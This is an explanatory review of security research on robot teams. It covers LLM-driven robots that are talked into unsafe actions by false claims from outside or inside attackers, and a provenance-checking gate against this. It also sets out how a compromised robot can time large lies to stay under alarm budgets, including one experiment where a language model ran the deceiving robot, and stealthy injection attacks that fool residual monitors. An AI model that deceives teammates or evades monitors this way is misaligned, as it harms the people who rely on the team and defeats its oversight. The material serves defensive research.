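The study measures several stages of an attack separately. **Endorsement** is the share of the outsider's attempts in which the first robot passes the claim on and at least one teammate accepts, uses or forwards it. **Activation** is the share of endorsed claims for which follow-up messages lead to an unsafe action, a broken rule or further spreading, so an activation rate of 100% doesn't mean that every attack caused an unsafe action. **Information uptake** is the share of delivered false messages that the receiving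 robot believes, repeats or uses in its planning, rather than just politely acknowledging.

The **action-propagation score** measures what the robots do. In simplified form, it is

$$C_{\text{act}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} v_q\,w_q$$

where $Q$ is the list of unsafe actions possible in the task, such as "robot 3 leaves its zone". The severity $v_q$ is between 0 and 1, and is 0 if the action doesn't happen. The weight $w_q$ is 1 for a directly caused action and higher if the claim travelled through several robots. If direct messages make three of six patrol robots leave their zones, the score is 0.5. The weights can push it above 1, so it isn't a percentage.

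The table shows the average scores, calculated from the paper's results for each task and model.

| Arrangement | Outsider, with safety instructions | Insider, with safety instructions | Outsider, without | Insider, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer dialogue | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 1.17 |
| Dialogue after a central plan | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Central planner with feedback | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
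| Average of all task and model results | 0.484 | 0.618 | 0.645 | 0.878 |

The central planner with feedback seems clearly safer than dialogue after a central plan, since both were tested on the same two tasks. Peer dialogue has the highest scores, but they come from three other tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

When given safety instructions, the robots endorsed the outsider's claims in 92.9% of attempts in peer dialogue, 45.5% after a central plan and 30.4% with a planner that took feedback. Matching items to carriers was harder to attack than patrolling, probably because the robots had to base handovers on inspection records.

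The insider's higher average comes largely from the hospital task, where filming counts as an extra step, so an insider who causes every unsafe action scores 1.5. Without that task, the averages with safety instructions are almost equal, at 0.47 for the outsider and 0.49 for the insider. The insider was faster, though, reaching its widest range of unsafe actions after 21.7 rounds on average, compared with 38.9 for the outsider.

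After a central plan, the outsider even did better than the insider when the prompts included safety instructions. On the ground-and-air patrol with GPT-4o, the outsider caused an average of 6.2 of nine possible unsafe actions, and the insider caused none. Each combination had only five runs, so individual results like these are uncertain.

Robots often accepted a false claim without acting on it. When an outsider attacked the ground-and-air patrol through a planner that took feedback, an average of 7.6 of the nine Qwen3 robots accepted the false information, but only 0.6 of the nine possible unsafe actions followed. In the warehouse patrol with peer dialogue, all six Qwen3 robots accepted it, and 5.6 of the six possible unsafe actions followed. The two attacks would look similarly harmful if we counted only the robots that accepted the claim.

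Safety instructions raised the models' average score for resisting direct unsafe requests from 65.5 to 91.4 out of 100, but reduced the action-propagation score by only 25% for the outsider and 30% for the insider. The instructions list what a robot must not do, but they don't help it check whether a teammate's report is true.

### What has happened on physical robots?

All these attacks on LLM teams took place in simulation. *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* uses software built to control real Unitree robots as well, but leaves tests on real teams to future work.

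In Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, a reporter describes watching a researcher from the security research group Darknavy take over a Unitree humanoid. After about a minute the robot stopped responding to its controller, then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* relays reports of a test in which speech alone hijacked a humanoid. That robot then took over a second one within minutes through a short-range wireless link, although the second robot had no network connection. According to OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*, robots also spread attacks to other robots in demonstrations at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai.

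These demonstrations show that attackers can use speech to compromise a real robot. But the hijacked humanoid passed on a software exploit, as in the Bluetooth attacks on Unitree's robots, rather than persuading a teammate's language model with a false claim.

### Checking what supports a claim

The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) argues that a robot should check who made a claim, whether its source has the authority to make it, and whether independent evidence supports it. Checking the sender's identity is not enough, because a genuine team member delivers the claims of both the outsider and the insider.

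*When Coordination Becomes a Threat* proposes a check of this kind, called the Claim Provenance and Verification Gate. Before a message reaches a robot's LLM or the central planner, the gate looks for supporting evidence, such as a local inspection or a verified record from the planner. It then labels the claim as verified, contradicted, unverified or in need of a local check. Verified messages pass unchanged, while the others pass with a warning that the claim doesn't prove, for example, that a zone is clear or that a handover has been approved.

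The researchers tested the gate with Qwen3 and safety instructions, using one task per arrangement and three runs of each attack. The table shows how often attacks led to a violation.

| Arrangement and task | Attacker | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer dialogue, warehouse patrol | Outsider | 93.3% | 44.4% |
| Peer dialogue, warehouse patrol | Insider | 100.0% | 55.6% |
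| Dialogue after a central plan, ground-and-air patrol | Outsider | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Dialogue after a central plan, ground-and-air patrol | Insider | 66.7% | 54.2% |
| Central planner with feedback, matching items | Outsider | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Central planner with feedback, matching items | Insider | 38.9% | 16.7% |
| Average | | 70.0% | 36.6% |

In some cases the robots repeated the false claim more often when the gate was in place, even though they acted on it less. The researchers explain that a robot may mention a claim while noting that nobody has verified it.

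With the gate, more than a third of the attacks still caused a violation, and the gate helped least against an insider acting after a central plan. It only adds a warning, so a robot can still act on the claim. The attacks also weren't designed to get around the gate. An attacker could, for instance, spoof the inspecting robot's camera to fake evidence for a false claim.

Like W-MSR, the gate could also lead a team to ignore an honest robot that alone has seen something, such as a fresh spill. A second robot can supply the missing evidence by checking for itself, as the survey robots do in *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (2026). The published results don't show how much the warnings slow down a team that isn't under attack.

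### Do newer models resist better?

The models in the August study were already old when it appeared. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o date from 2024 or earlier, and Qwen3 from 2025. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) tested a different attack on two newer models, the low-cost Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the more capable GPT-6.1 Sol.

In their simulation, four defenders tried to keep two or four intruders out of a protected region for 40 seconds. One compromised defender misreported an intruder's position by 10 units on a field 100 units wide. The researchers compared three kinds of team. In the commander team, one LLM assigned every defender's task. In the auction team, each defender's LLM adjusted its bids for tasks, and a fixed algorithm then gave each task to one defender. In the independent team, every defender took the task it had bid highest for.

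With Gemini, intruders got through the commander team in 22 of 60 episodes with false reports and 15 of 60 without them, an increase of 12 percentage points. The increase was 5 points for the auction team and 3 for the independent team. All three increases are small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the models is much clearer, since with GPT-6.1 Sol as commander, intruders got through in 4 of 60 episodes with false reports and 8 of 60 without them.

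This is encouraging, but the attacker falsified coordinates and didn't try to persuade anyone. The software kept whichever report had the latest observation time, so the models never had to judge whether a teammate's sentence was believable. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Sol would resist the claims in the August study. The compromised defender also never falsified its bids, which would be an obvious way to attack the auction.

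Even without false reports, intruders got through in 15% of episodes with the auction team and 32% with the commander team. This differs from the 2023 result, in which a central planner beat peer dialogue, but the robots in the auction exchanged bids instead of debating. A central planner also depends on orders reaching every robot. With limited radio range, only 61% of the commander's orders to change tasks arrived, and the commander team's failure rate rose by 18 points, while the auction team's fell by 2.

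GPT-6.1 Sol was still easy to deceive with pictures. Ullah and colleagues gave the models an image of each approaching object and showed some intruders as drones built from stuffed birds. As commander, GPT-6.1 Sol left intruders without a pursuer in 61% of its decisions about them, up from 16% with ordinary drone images. A one-sentence warning in the prompt that some intruders might look like birds reduced this to 25%. With the same warning, Gemini's rate was still 42%. The provenance gate also works by adding warnings, so it may help newer models more than it helped Qwen3, but nobody has published a test of this.

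## How much harm can a compromised robot do without being noticed?

A robot has to leave its work to go and check a teammate's claim, so most teams can check only some claims, and a compromised robot can lie about the rest. How much harm it can do unnoticed depends on what triggers the team's alarms and how often the team checks.

### From a disagreement to an alarm

Detectors usually start from a residual, the difference between a robot's report and a check on it. If robot C reports a ground temperature of 21 degrees and robot D later measures 18 at the same spot, the residual is 3 degrees. Some difference is normal because both sensors are noisy. If a single measurement has a standard deviation of one "noise unit", the residual between two uncompromised robots has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4 noise units.

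A threshold test raises an alarm when a single residual is too large. With a threshold of 2.77 noise units, two honest robots set it off in 5% of checks. A running-sum test, or CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), catches a robot whose reports are repeatedly a little off. After each check, it updates a sum $S$:

$$S \leftarrow \max\{0,\; S + |r| - \kappa\}$$

Here $|r|$ is the size of the residual and $\kappa$ is an allowance for normal noise. Suppose $\kappa$ is 1.69 noise units and the alarm goes off when the sum $S$ exceeds 1.6. Without an attack, residuals average about 1.1 in size, so $S$ usually falls back to zero. Two residuals of 2.6 in a row would each pass the threshold test, but they raise $S$ from zero to 0.91 and then to 1.82, which sets off the alarm.

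Designers choose these settings to get an acceptable false-alarm rate, and *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) gives procedures for doing so.

### Stealth as a limit on extra alarms

An attacker can trigger some alarms without being noticed, because uncompromised robots trigger them too. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) contrasts two kinds of attacker. A zero-alarm attacker keeps every test result at or below the threshold, which limits the damage it can do. The lack of alarms can itself be suspicious, since at a false-alarm rate of 5%, an uncompromised robot passes 100 checks without an alarm less than 1% of the time. A hidden attacker triggers alarms at the normal rate, and can do unlimited damage unless the team has other ways to detect it. The test raises one alarm whether the result is just above the threshold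 or a thousand times larger, so the attacker can send extremely inaccurate data on the checks where it triggers an alarm.

*Lie Rarely, Lie Big*, a study from October 2026, uses a definition between these two. An attack is stealthy if the compromised robot's expected number of threshold alarms per mission is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than an honest robot's, and the same is true of its CUSUM alarms. The limit applies to the average, so a single mission may have more than $\varepsilon$ extra alarms.

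### Four robots mapping a grid

The study's main simulations have four robots measuring the 36 cells of a grid. Each cell has a true value between 0 and 25 noise units. Each robot can make 14 measurements; nine each would cover the grid, leaving five for checking what others have reported. The robots regularly send their maps to their neighbours, and each robot must send all its neighbours the same map.

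If only one robot has measured a cell, the map uses that robot's value. If a second robot measures the cell and the two values differ by at most 2.77 noise units, the map uses their average. If they differ by more, the team drops the cell.

One compromised robot can add any error to its own measurements, as long as the reported value stays within the allowed range. It knows the detectors' settings and which robots are linked, but not which of its records the others will check. W-MSR would have to judge its reports by comparing them with other reports, whereas these robots can check a report by measuring the cell again.

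A lie can cause an alarm only if a neighbour checks it. Suppose each neighbour $j$ picks records to check at random from the unconfirmed ones that its own neighbours have made. If it makes at least $s_j$ checks while the record is unconfirmed, choosing from at most $E_j$ records each time, the probability $q$ that some neighbour checks the record satisfies

$$q \ge 1 - \prod_j \Big(1 - \frac{1}{E_j}\Big)^{s_j}$$

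If one neighbour makes three checks, each time choosing from ten records, a given record has at least a 27% chance of being checked. With two such neighbours, the chance is at least 47%. These minimums are lower if the neighbours have many other neighbours, because they then choose from more records at each check. They are also lower for records made late in the mission, when the neighbours have fewer measurements left.

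### Why a few big lies do more damage

Suppose the compromised robot is the first to report a cell and adds an error of 25 noise units. If no other robot checks the report, the map is wrong by 25 noise units at that cell. If a neighbour checks it, the check almost certainly raises an alarm and the team drops the cell, so the false report adds no error to the map. An honest robot's report would raise an alarm in 5% of checks, so each false report that is checked adds about 0.95 alarms on average.

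If the checking probability $q$ is 0.35, each lie causes an average of 0.35 × 0.95, or about 0.33, extra alarms. An attacker allowed one extra alarm can therefore tell three lies. About two of them escape a check, and together they add about 49 noise units of error to the map. If $q$ is 0.70, the attacker can tell only 1.5 lies on average, of which 30% escape a check, and the added error is about 11 noise units. Doubling the checking probability cuts the error by more than three quarters, because the attacker can tell fewer lies and a smaller share of them escape a check.

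The general form of this approximate bound, for cells that the compromised robot reports first, is

$$D \lesssim \frac{\varepsilon V (1-q)}{(1-\beta)\,q}$$

where $D$ is the total error added to the map, $V$ is the value range, $\beta$ is the false-alarm rate and $q$ is the lowest checking probability of any record.

Medium-sized lies are a poor choice for the attacker. A check catches an error of 5 noise units about 94% of the time, so it costs nearly as much as an error of 25 and does a fifth of the damage. Very small errors are different. They do little harm, but they hardly raise the number of alarms either, and when one passes a check, half of it remains in the average. The study's formulas give the following damage per extra threshold alarm, in noise units:

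| Probability of a check | Errors of 25 noise units | Very small errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 49 | 15 |
| 0.70 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.89 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

The attacker does best by introducing rare, large errors when the checking probability is below about 0.89. Above that, small errors do more damage per alarm, although the CUSUM test is designed to catch them.

When a neighbour has already measured the cell, the attacker can also see that value and report one 1.69 noise units away, which triggers neither test. This shifts the average by about 0.85 noise units with no risk of detection. The full bound allows for about 1.65 noise units of damage on each such record.

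### Saving lies for the end

Every record carries its author's name, so the compromised robot can count how many measurements its neighbours have left. Once they have none, $q$ is zero and the compromised robot can put a full lie in every remaining record without triggering an alarm. Careful checking earlier in the mission doesn't help if the attacker has saved some of its own measurements until then.

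The proposed remedy is a deadline for new records, with each robot reserving some checks for afterwards. If neighbour $j$ reserves $R_j$ checks and chooses from at most $E_j$ records, then

$$q \ge 1 - \exp\Big(-\sum_j \frac{R_j}{E_j}\Big)$$

To guarantee a checking probability of 0.70, the sum must be at least 1.2. Two neighbours that each choose from ten records would have to reserve six checks each, but the robots in the study have only five spare measurements. A designer would need to give the robots more measurements, cover less of the grid or accept a weaker guarantee. The researchers did not simulate the deadline.

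### What happened in the simulations

The researchers first tested the checking formula on honest teams over ten missions, following the records of the robot with the fewest links. Scripted robots, which always used their five spare measurements for random checks, checked 35% of its records, compared with a guaranteed average of 19%. Robots run by Qwen3-8B, a small language model from 2025, checked 72%, compared with a guaranteed 41%. The researchers warned these robots in the prompt that a teammate might be lying but didn't tell them how much to check.

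The researchers then gave the least-connected robot a scripted version of the worst attack. The table shows the average damage over ten missions per setting. Here cell values run from 0 to 100 and a noise unit is 4, so damage of 118 is about 30 noise units. The bounds include the cells a neighbour measured first.

| Extra alarms allowed | Damage, scripted team | Bound | Damage, language-model team | Bound for the alarms actually caused |
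|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 63 | 84 | 20 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 86 | 122 | 59 | 55 |
| 1 | 118 | 216 | 65 | 118 |
| 2 | 278 | 582 | 99 | 279 |

The language-model team suffered less damage because it checked roughly 60% to 70% of the attacker's records, compared with 37%. Only one result exceeded its bound (59 against 55), and the difference is well within the uncertainty of ten missions.

Against the language-model team, the attack always caused more alarms than its budget allowed. With a budget of 2, for example, it caused 3.8. This happened partly because two neighbours sometimes checked the same lie and each raised an alarm. The attacker had also budgeted only for threshold alarms, but a large lie usually set off the CUSUM test too.

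In a third experiment, a language model controlled the compromised robot too. Its prompt explained both tests and gave the alarm budget and the number of alarms it had caused so far, but suggested no strategy. The model sent about 12 false values per mission, at least 90% of them at one end of the value range, much like the worst attack. But it caused 10 to 12 extra threshold alarms whatever its budget, and set off every neighbour's CUSUM test in every mission. The damage ranged from 48 to 118, whereas the scripted attacker had done 59 to 65 with at most 1.4 extra alarms. This is weak evidence about more capable models, which may be much better at keeping to a budget.

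The language-model team broke two of the proof's assumptions. The robots announced their plans and took each other's into account, so they did not choose their checks independently. Sometimes more than one robot re-measured the same cell, which the damage bound doesn't allow for.

Another assumption, that robots don't choose what to check based on the reported value, did hold. The language-model robots checked 68% of the full lies and 62% of the honest records, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The scripted attacker's biggest lies were always exactly 0 or 100, an obvious clue that the robots overlooked. A rule to check extreme values first would expose this attacker sooner, though the attacker could switch to less extreme lies.

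The number of checks a robot made per mission was also unpredictable, ranging from 1 to 13 with the same prompt. A designer who needs a specific checking probability can't rely on a prompt to produce it, which is a good reason to build the reserve into the team's software.

### When the monitor sees nothing unusual

In the survey, a neighbour can detect a large false reading by measuring the same cell. Many monitors have no independent measurement and instead compare the sensors' reports with a mathematical model's predictions. The difference is called the residual. An attack that leaves the reports exactly as they would be in normal operation doesn't change the residual, so no alarm threshold can detect it.

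*Perfectly Undetectable Reflection and Scaling False Data Injection Attacks via Affine Transformation* (Ueda and Kwon, 2024) demonstrates this with a TurtleBot 3, a small wheeled robot under remote control. The attacker reverses every turn command and mirrors the robot's position reports. When the controller orders a left turn, the robot turns right, but the controller receives a report of a left turn. The attacker doesn't need to know how the controller works. Planned mutual observation is meant to expose such attacks, since a teammate watching the robot could notice the wrong turn.

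A zero-dynamics attack can stay hidden without altering the robots' reports. *Detection of Stealthy Adversaries for Networked Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani, 2022) describes a test on five small drones flying in a V formation. The attacker pushed drone 4 out of place. Drones 1 and 5 would normally have moved in response, so the attacker sent them commands that cancelled this reaction. The ground station measured only the positions of drones 3 and 5, which matched its model's predictions.

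This kind of attack is possible if there are a hidden error $x_0$, a set of pushes $u_0$ and a growth rate $\lambda$ for which

$$\lambda x_0 = A x_0 + B u_0 \qquad C x_0 = 0$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the formation moves without an attack, $B$ which drones the attacker can push, and $C$ what the monitor measures. The first equation means pushes growing as $u_0 e^{\lambda t}$ keep the error growing as $x_0 e^{\lambda t}$. The second means this error never appears in the measurements. If $\lambda$ is positive, the formation drifts apart faster and faster. In the drone test, $\lambda$ was 0.5 per second, so the error doubled about every 1.4 seconds.

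The attacker needs an accurate model of at least the part of the team it attacks. It also has to create a small initial error. *Strategic Topology Switching for Security* (Mao, Akyol and Zhang, 2017) shows that the attack has no effect without one.

A covert attack requires full knowledge of the model but gives the attacker more freedom. The attacker can push a robot in any way, calculate the effect on the measurements, and subtract it from the data sent to the monitor.

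### Extra measurements and changing links

More measurements can reveal a zero-dynamics attack because the attack then has fewer ways to change the robots' states without affecting a measurement. In the drone tests, drones 1 and 3 each had a monitor that used their neighbours' positions as well as their own. When either monitor raised an alarm, the team changed which drones exchanged data, to see whether the ground station would then detect the attack too.

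| Attack | Detected by a drone's monitor | Detected by the ground station |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-dynamics, first test | 3.2 s | Not detected |
| Zero-dynamics, second test | 5.1 s | 5.6 s |
| Covert, starting at 5 s | 6.4 s | Not detected |

In the first test, drone 4 hit the safety net after about 9.8 seconds, so its neighbour's alarm came more than 6 seconds before the crash. The drones' monitors detected the covert attack because the attacker had altered only the data sent to the ground station. An attacker who could also falsify the positions that neighbours exchange might have escaped detection. The test conditions also favoured detection, since all the monitors ran on one central computer with precise data from a motion-capture system.

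Changing the links can expose an attack because the attacker calculated its pushes for the old network. With different links, the drones react to each other differently and the pushes may no longer cancel those reactions. The first test shows that not every change works. Mao, Akyol and Zhang therefore worked out which networks a team should switch between, and their method doesn't require the defender to know when the attack started or how many robots it affects.

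Attackers can adapt to this defence as well. *Novel Stealthy Attack and Defense Strategies for Networked Control Systems* (Mao, Jafarnejadsani and colleagues, 2019) describes two such attacks and proposes ways to detect both. In the first, an attacker who knows about the switching pauses the attack, recalculates it for the new network and resumes. In the second, the attacker secretly alters the links when the team switches, so that the original attack keeps working.

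### Steering a team through its messages

An attacker may also steer robots without sending them commands, by replacing the messages they receive from teammates. *Mitigation and Resiliency of Multi-Agent Systems Subject to Malicious Cyber Attacks* (Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues, 2020) calls this a controllability attack. The attacker replaces all incoming messages for some of the robots, which then influence the robots that listen to them, including any whose own links are untouched.

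The attack works if false messages can bring each directly attacked robot to any state the attacker wants, and if those robots' movements can do the same to the others. The second condition depends on the robots' dynamics and on which robots listen to which. In a simulated team of six, attacking the links into robots 4, 5 and 6 was enough to steer robots 1, 2 and 3. Attacking robot 4 didn't help steer those three, because none of them listened to it. The attacker still had to target robot 4 directly to control it, because it couldn't be steered through robots 5 and 6.

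Controllability alone doesn't make an attack invisible. The companion paper *Undetectable Cyber Attacks on Communication Links in Multi-Agent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that calculate residuals by comparing their own values with the ones they receive. A root is a robot whose values can affect the whole team. If an attacker sends a root a constant false value, all the robots eventually agree with each other and with the false value, so every residual falls to zero.

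If the attacked robots are not roots, they move away from the rest of the team, and any unaffected robot that receives their messages will detect this. To hide it, the attacker also has to falsify their outgoing messages, using a simulation of how they would have behaved without the attack. The proposed defence makes robots exchange an additional value, which each one calculates from its estimated state using settings that the attacker doesn't know. The defence fails if the attacker learns those settings.

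*Resource-Aware Stealthy Attacks in Vehicle Platoons* (Eslami and Pirani, 2025) applies the idea to a line of vehicles that follow a leader. The attacker falsifies all the leader's outgoing messages so that they describe an imaginary leader. The attacker has to know the real leader's position, speed and acceleration at every moment, but needs no model of the vehicles. In the simulation, the real leader drove at about 20 metres per second while four followers slowed to the imaginary leader's 10. The followers kept the correct distances from each other, and their residuals returned to zero.

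The residuals rise while the followers are slowing down, but they also rise during ordinary changes of speed. An attacker can therefore start during an ordinary change so that the alarm passes for a false one. Eslami and Pirani recommend using detectors that can distinguish an attack from an ordinary change of speed, and changing which followers receive the leader's messages.

If the leader's own links are secure, the vehicles that listen to it directly will notice any attempt to lead them away. The attacker can still lead away vehicles further back, but only by falsifying every message into and out of their group. All these residuals compare a vehicle's own state with what it receives by radio. With a forward-facing radar, the first follower could detect the attack without relying on radio messages, because the gap to the real leader would be growing by about 10 metres every second.

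## Would authenticated messages solve the problem?

Many attacks described so far work only because a robot can't tell who wrote a message. Cryptography solves that part of the problem. The simplest tool is a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver uses the same key to repeat the calculation, and discards the message if the tags differ. Without the key, an attacker has about one chance in 18 quintillion of guessing a 64-bit tag. A counter in each message stops an attacker from replaying old ones, and encryption keeps outsiders from reading them.

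A digital signature works similarly but uses two keys. The sender signs with a private key and everyone else checks the signature with a public key, so receivers can verify signatures but not produce them.

This would have defeated the interceptor that learned which of 16 bits to flip, because changing even one bit invalidates the tag. The interceptor could then only block messages. Several of the break-ins on commercial robots also relied on a missing check of this kind. There is little reason to run a robot team without authentication, but it leaves several attacks untouched:

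| Attack | What authentication achieves |
|---|---|
| An outsider alters, forges or replays messages | Receivers discard them |
| One member poses as another | Receivers notice only if each robot has a key of its own |
| A jammer blocks the channel | Nothing, because no message arrives |
| An attacker spoofs a robot's sensor | Nothing, because the robot signs the false reading itself |
| A compromised robot lies under its own name | Nothing, because its key is valid |
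| An attacker invents members of an open team | Depends on who hands out keys, and to whom |

The second row matters because many small systems use one key for the whole team, so any member can produce a valid tag under any name. The last row is an organisational problem. A warehouse operator can install keys before the robots start work, but when robots from different owners meet during a search, somebody has to decide which newcomers get a key. If anyone can get ten keys, a Sybil attacker will have ten valid identities.

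### What keys cost a small robot

*RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) measures how long cryptography takes on a 50 MHz chip that sells for about €3. Calculating a message authentication code (MAC) for a message of up to 39 bytes took 5.36 milliseconds. At that speed, checking 100 messages a second would take more than half of the chip's time. A robot's main computer is usually much faster. The one in the paper's test robot has four 1.8 GHz cores.

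Distributing the keys is often harder than using them. Gil and colleagues cite tight limits on delay and the difficulty of supplying keys to huge numbers of devices. They describe methods that derive keys from the physical properties of the radio channel, but think these need further development to compete with standard cryptography.

Gandhi and colleagues use two levels of keys. The owner writes a master key into every robot once and sends out a new key for each mission. Each message with a mission key includes a higher sequence number than the last, so an attacker can't make the robots accept an old key again. But all the robots share the master key, so an attacker who extracted it from one robot could forge messages for the whole fleet.

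### What one robot with valid keys can do

In their 2021 study of Byzantine threats, Deng and colleagues tested how much damage a single compromised robot can do in realistic tasks. They assembled five typical workloads from published research and ROS packages, and wrote down what each team had to achieve as a formula. For mapping, it was

$$\Diamond_{[0,T]}\; \frac{M(t)}{M} \ge w$$

The mapped area $M(t)$ must reach at least a share $w$ of the total area $M$ before the deadline $T$. The program simulated the task repeatedly, each time changing or dropping messages from the compromised robot, and kept the changes that brought the team closer to failure. This search method is known as fuzzing.

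The program found three kinds of attack: stealing tasks, poisoning the shared map, and altering orders the robot was supposed to pass on. The researchers then measured their effects in simulation, with three to five robots in most tasks and 10 to 20 in the formation task.

| Task | What the compromised robot falsified | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting targets, central server | Its position and status | It received every task and completed none |
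| Mapping, central server | Its status | Mapping took 31% to 56% longer |
| Mapping, central server | Its map | Accuracy of the shared map fell almost to zero |
| Mapping, robots bid for areas | Its bids | The team never finished |
| Mapping, robots bid for areas | Its map | The robots explored everything but could not merge their maps |
| Mapping, robots merge maps when they meet | Distant parts of its map | Mapping took longer and the maps did not merge correctly |
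| Forming a line | Orders it passed on | Other robots took up the wrong formation |

A test with one idle robot separated these effects from the loss of a worker. The idle robot lengthened the first task by 12% to 26% and central mapping by 4% to 18%, so the false messages did additional harm. Tests with three real TurtleBot3 robots in a small maze gave similar results. The team with a central server reached none of its targets when one robot stole the tasks, and mapping took 28% longer.

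Authentication could have stopped only the last attack in the table. If the operator signs the original order, a robot that passes it on can't change it unnoticed. In the other attacks, the robot sends false information about its own position, bids or map, and its signature on that information would be genuine.

Deng and colleagues suggest checking whether messages are physically plausible. A robot can't move further between two reports than its top speed allows, so this check would expose a robot that claims to be next to every new target. But an attacker who knows the rule can send false reports that satisfy it.

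### Machines that can ram each other

For decades, computer scientists have used Byzantine fault tolerance to deal with computers that send false information. In its classical form, several computers run the same program and exchange messages to agree on the result, which stays correct as long as only a limited number of them are faulty. An aircraft or a bank can use this method to keep a faulty computer from affecting its users.

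Gandhi and colleagues explain why replicating a control program is poorly suited to robots. If all the copies run on the robot itself, an attacker who captures it can probably compromise them all. If the copies run on other robots, every steering decision depends on radio links that form and break as the team moves, and a robot that briefly loses contact could crash even without an attack.

The honest members of a computer network can protect themselves by ignoring a faulty one, but ignoring a robot doesn't stop it from blocking an aisle or driving into a shelf. Its teammates also can't see its sensor readings, so it can swerve left and report a strong wind from the right to explain the movement.

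### How robots can audit one another

RoboRebound therefore aims to switch off a compromised robot within a fixed time, rather than hide its actions. Gandhi and colleagues call this guarantee bounded-time interaction. The designer chooses $f_{\max}$, the largest number of compromised robots the team should withstand.

Each robot needs two small extra chips. One sits between the sensors and the main computer, and the other between the main computer and both the motors and the radio. An attacker may reprogram the main computer but is assumed to lack the time and equipment to tamper with the chips. The chips run programs of 106 and 145 lines, short enough for people to check carefully.

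The audit works as follows:

1. **Record.** The main computer logs every sensor reading, message and motor command. The chips see the same data and condense them into a running fingerprint, $h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, d_i)$, where $d_i$ is the newest entry and $H$ is a hash function. Changing or deleting any earlier entry would change the final fingerprint.
2. **Request.** Every few seconds, the robot sends its recent log to at least $f_{\max}+1$ nearby robots, with the fingerprints authenticated by its chips.
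3. **Replay.** Each auditor feeds the logged inputs into its own copy of the control program. It checks that the program produces the logged commands and messages, and that the log matches the fingerprints.
4. **Approve.** If everything matches, the auditor returns a token that is valid for a limited time.
5. **Switch off.** The chip in front of the motors counts valid tokens. If it has fewer than $f_{\max}+1$, it puts the robot into a safe mode and stops passing on its commands and messages.

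Compromised robots can approve each other, but there are at most $f_{\max}$ of them, so at least one token must come from an honest auditor. A robot that refuses audits or drives out of range also runs out of tokens.

In a simulation, 25 robots had to gather at a destination. After 15 seconds, one of them began sending false positions under its teammates' names, which made the path ahead look blocked. Without RoboRebound, the attack was still keeping the other robots away from the destination after 150 seconds. With RoboRebound, the attack briefly disturbed the formation, the attacking robot's tokens expired, and the others ended up roughly where they would have been without an attack.

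The method guarantees that a robot loses its ability to act no later than one token lifetime after it first misbehaves. Gandhi and colleagues don't give this lifetime in seconds, but it has to be longer than the interval between audits, which was 4 seconds in most tests. In that time, the warehouse robots they mention, which drive at 8 metres per second, could travel 32 metres, far enough to hit something. The method suits flocking, where a team can recover from a short disturbance, better than crowded aisles. Drones would also need a safe mode that lands them instead of cutting their motors.

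With $f_{\max}=3$ and ten neighbours, the worst-case load was only 17% for the chip in front of the motors and 6% for the other. The added load on the radios was much greater. In the team of 25, each log grew by about 0.8 kilobytes per second, and sending it to four auditors takes about 26 kilobits per second, compared with about 0.15 for the robots' ordinary position messages. Wi-Fi can easily carry this, but some robot radios are limited to a few kilobits per second. In simulations of up to 324 robots, the overhead per robot levelled off because each one dealt only with robots in radio range. No honest robot was switched off by mistake in these tests.

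An audit shows that a robot followed its program, but it doesn't show that the inputs were true. If an attacker spoofs a satellite receiver, the chip certifies the false position, the auditors' replay produces the same wrong turn, and the robot passes. The control program must also be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same outputs. This rules out policies that choose at random, which a robot may need when an attacker falsifies its observations. Small chips would have trouble handling the volume of data from a lidar, and they are hard to add to existing robots.

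Jamming could make honest robots lose their tokens, because the defence treats a robot that can't reach enough auditors like a compromised one. Gandhi and colleagues think radio range usually makes it impractical for attackers to isolate a robot by surrounding it, but a jammer could isolate a robot without surrounding it.

### Making robots pay for their reports

A team without special chips can instead limit how often its robots listen to unreliable teammates. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, did this with a blockchain, a shared log that every robot keeps a copy of. A robot can't tell different teammates different things in this log, because they all end up with the same entries. A majority of the robots must agree on each new block of entries. The log also holds a program, called a smart contract,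 that every robot runs on the same data.

The robots had to estimate what share of a floor's tiles was white. Submitting an estimate cost 40 tokens. Once the contract had as many estimates as there were robots, it discarded those more than 20 percentage points from the team's current estimate and averaged the rest. Robots with accepted estimates got their tokens back and split the tokens of those whose estimates were rejected. For example, if the contract accepts 13 of 16 estimates, the three rejected robots lose 120 tokens, and each of the other 13 gains about nine.

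Every robot also received 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that all of them could take part at the beginning. These payments soon became rare. Blocks were at least 15 seconds apart, so more than two hours passed between the payments at blocks 512 and 1,024. A liar with no other income needed two payments to submit one estimate. A robot's balance therefore worked like a reputation that it had to spend to submit estimates.

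In the main test, 24 small physical robots drove over a floor with 25% white tiles, and up to nine of them always reported 0%. Even with nine robots doing this, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, whereas a plain average of the reports would be about 9 points too low. The team took longer to settle on an answer when more robots gave false reports. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of which gave false reports, the median error stayed below 3 points.

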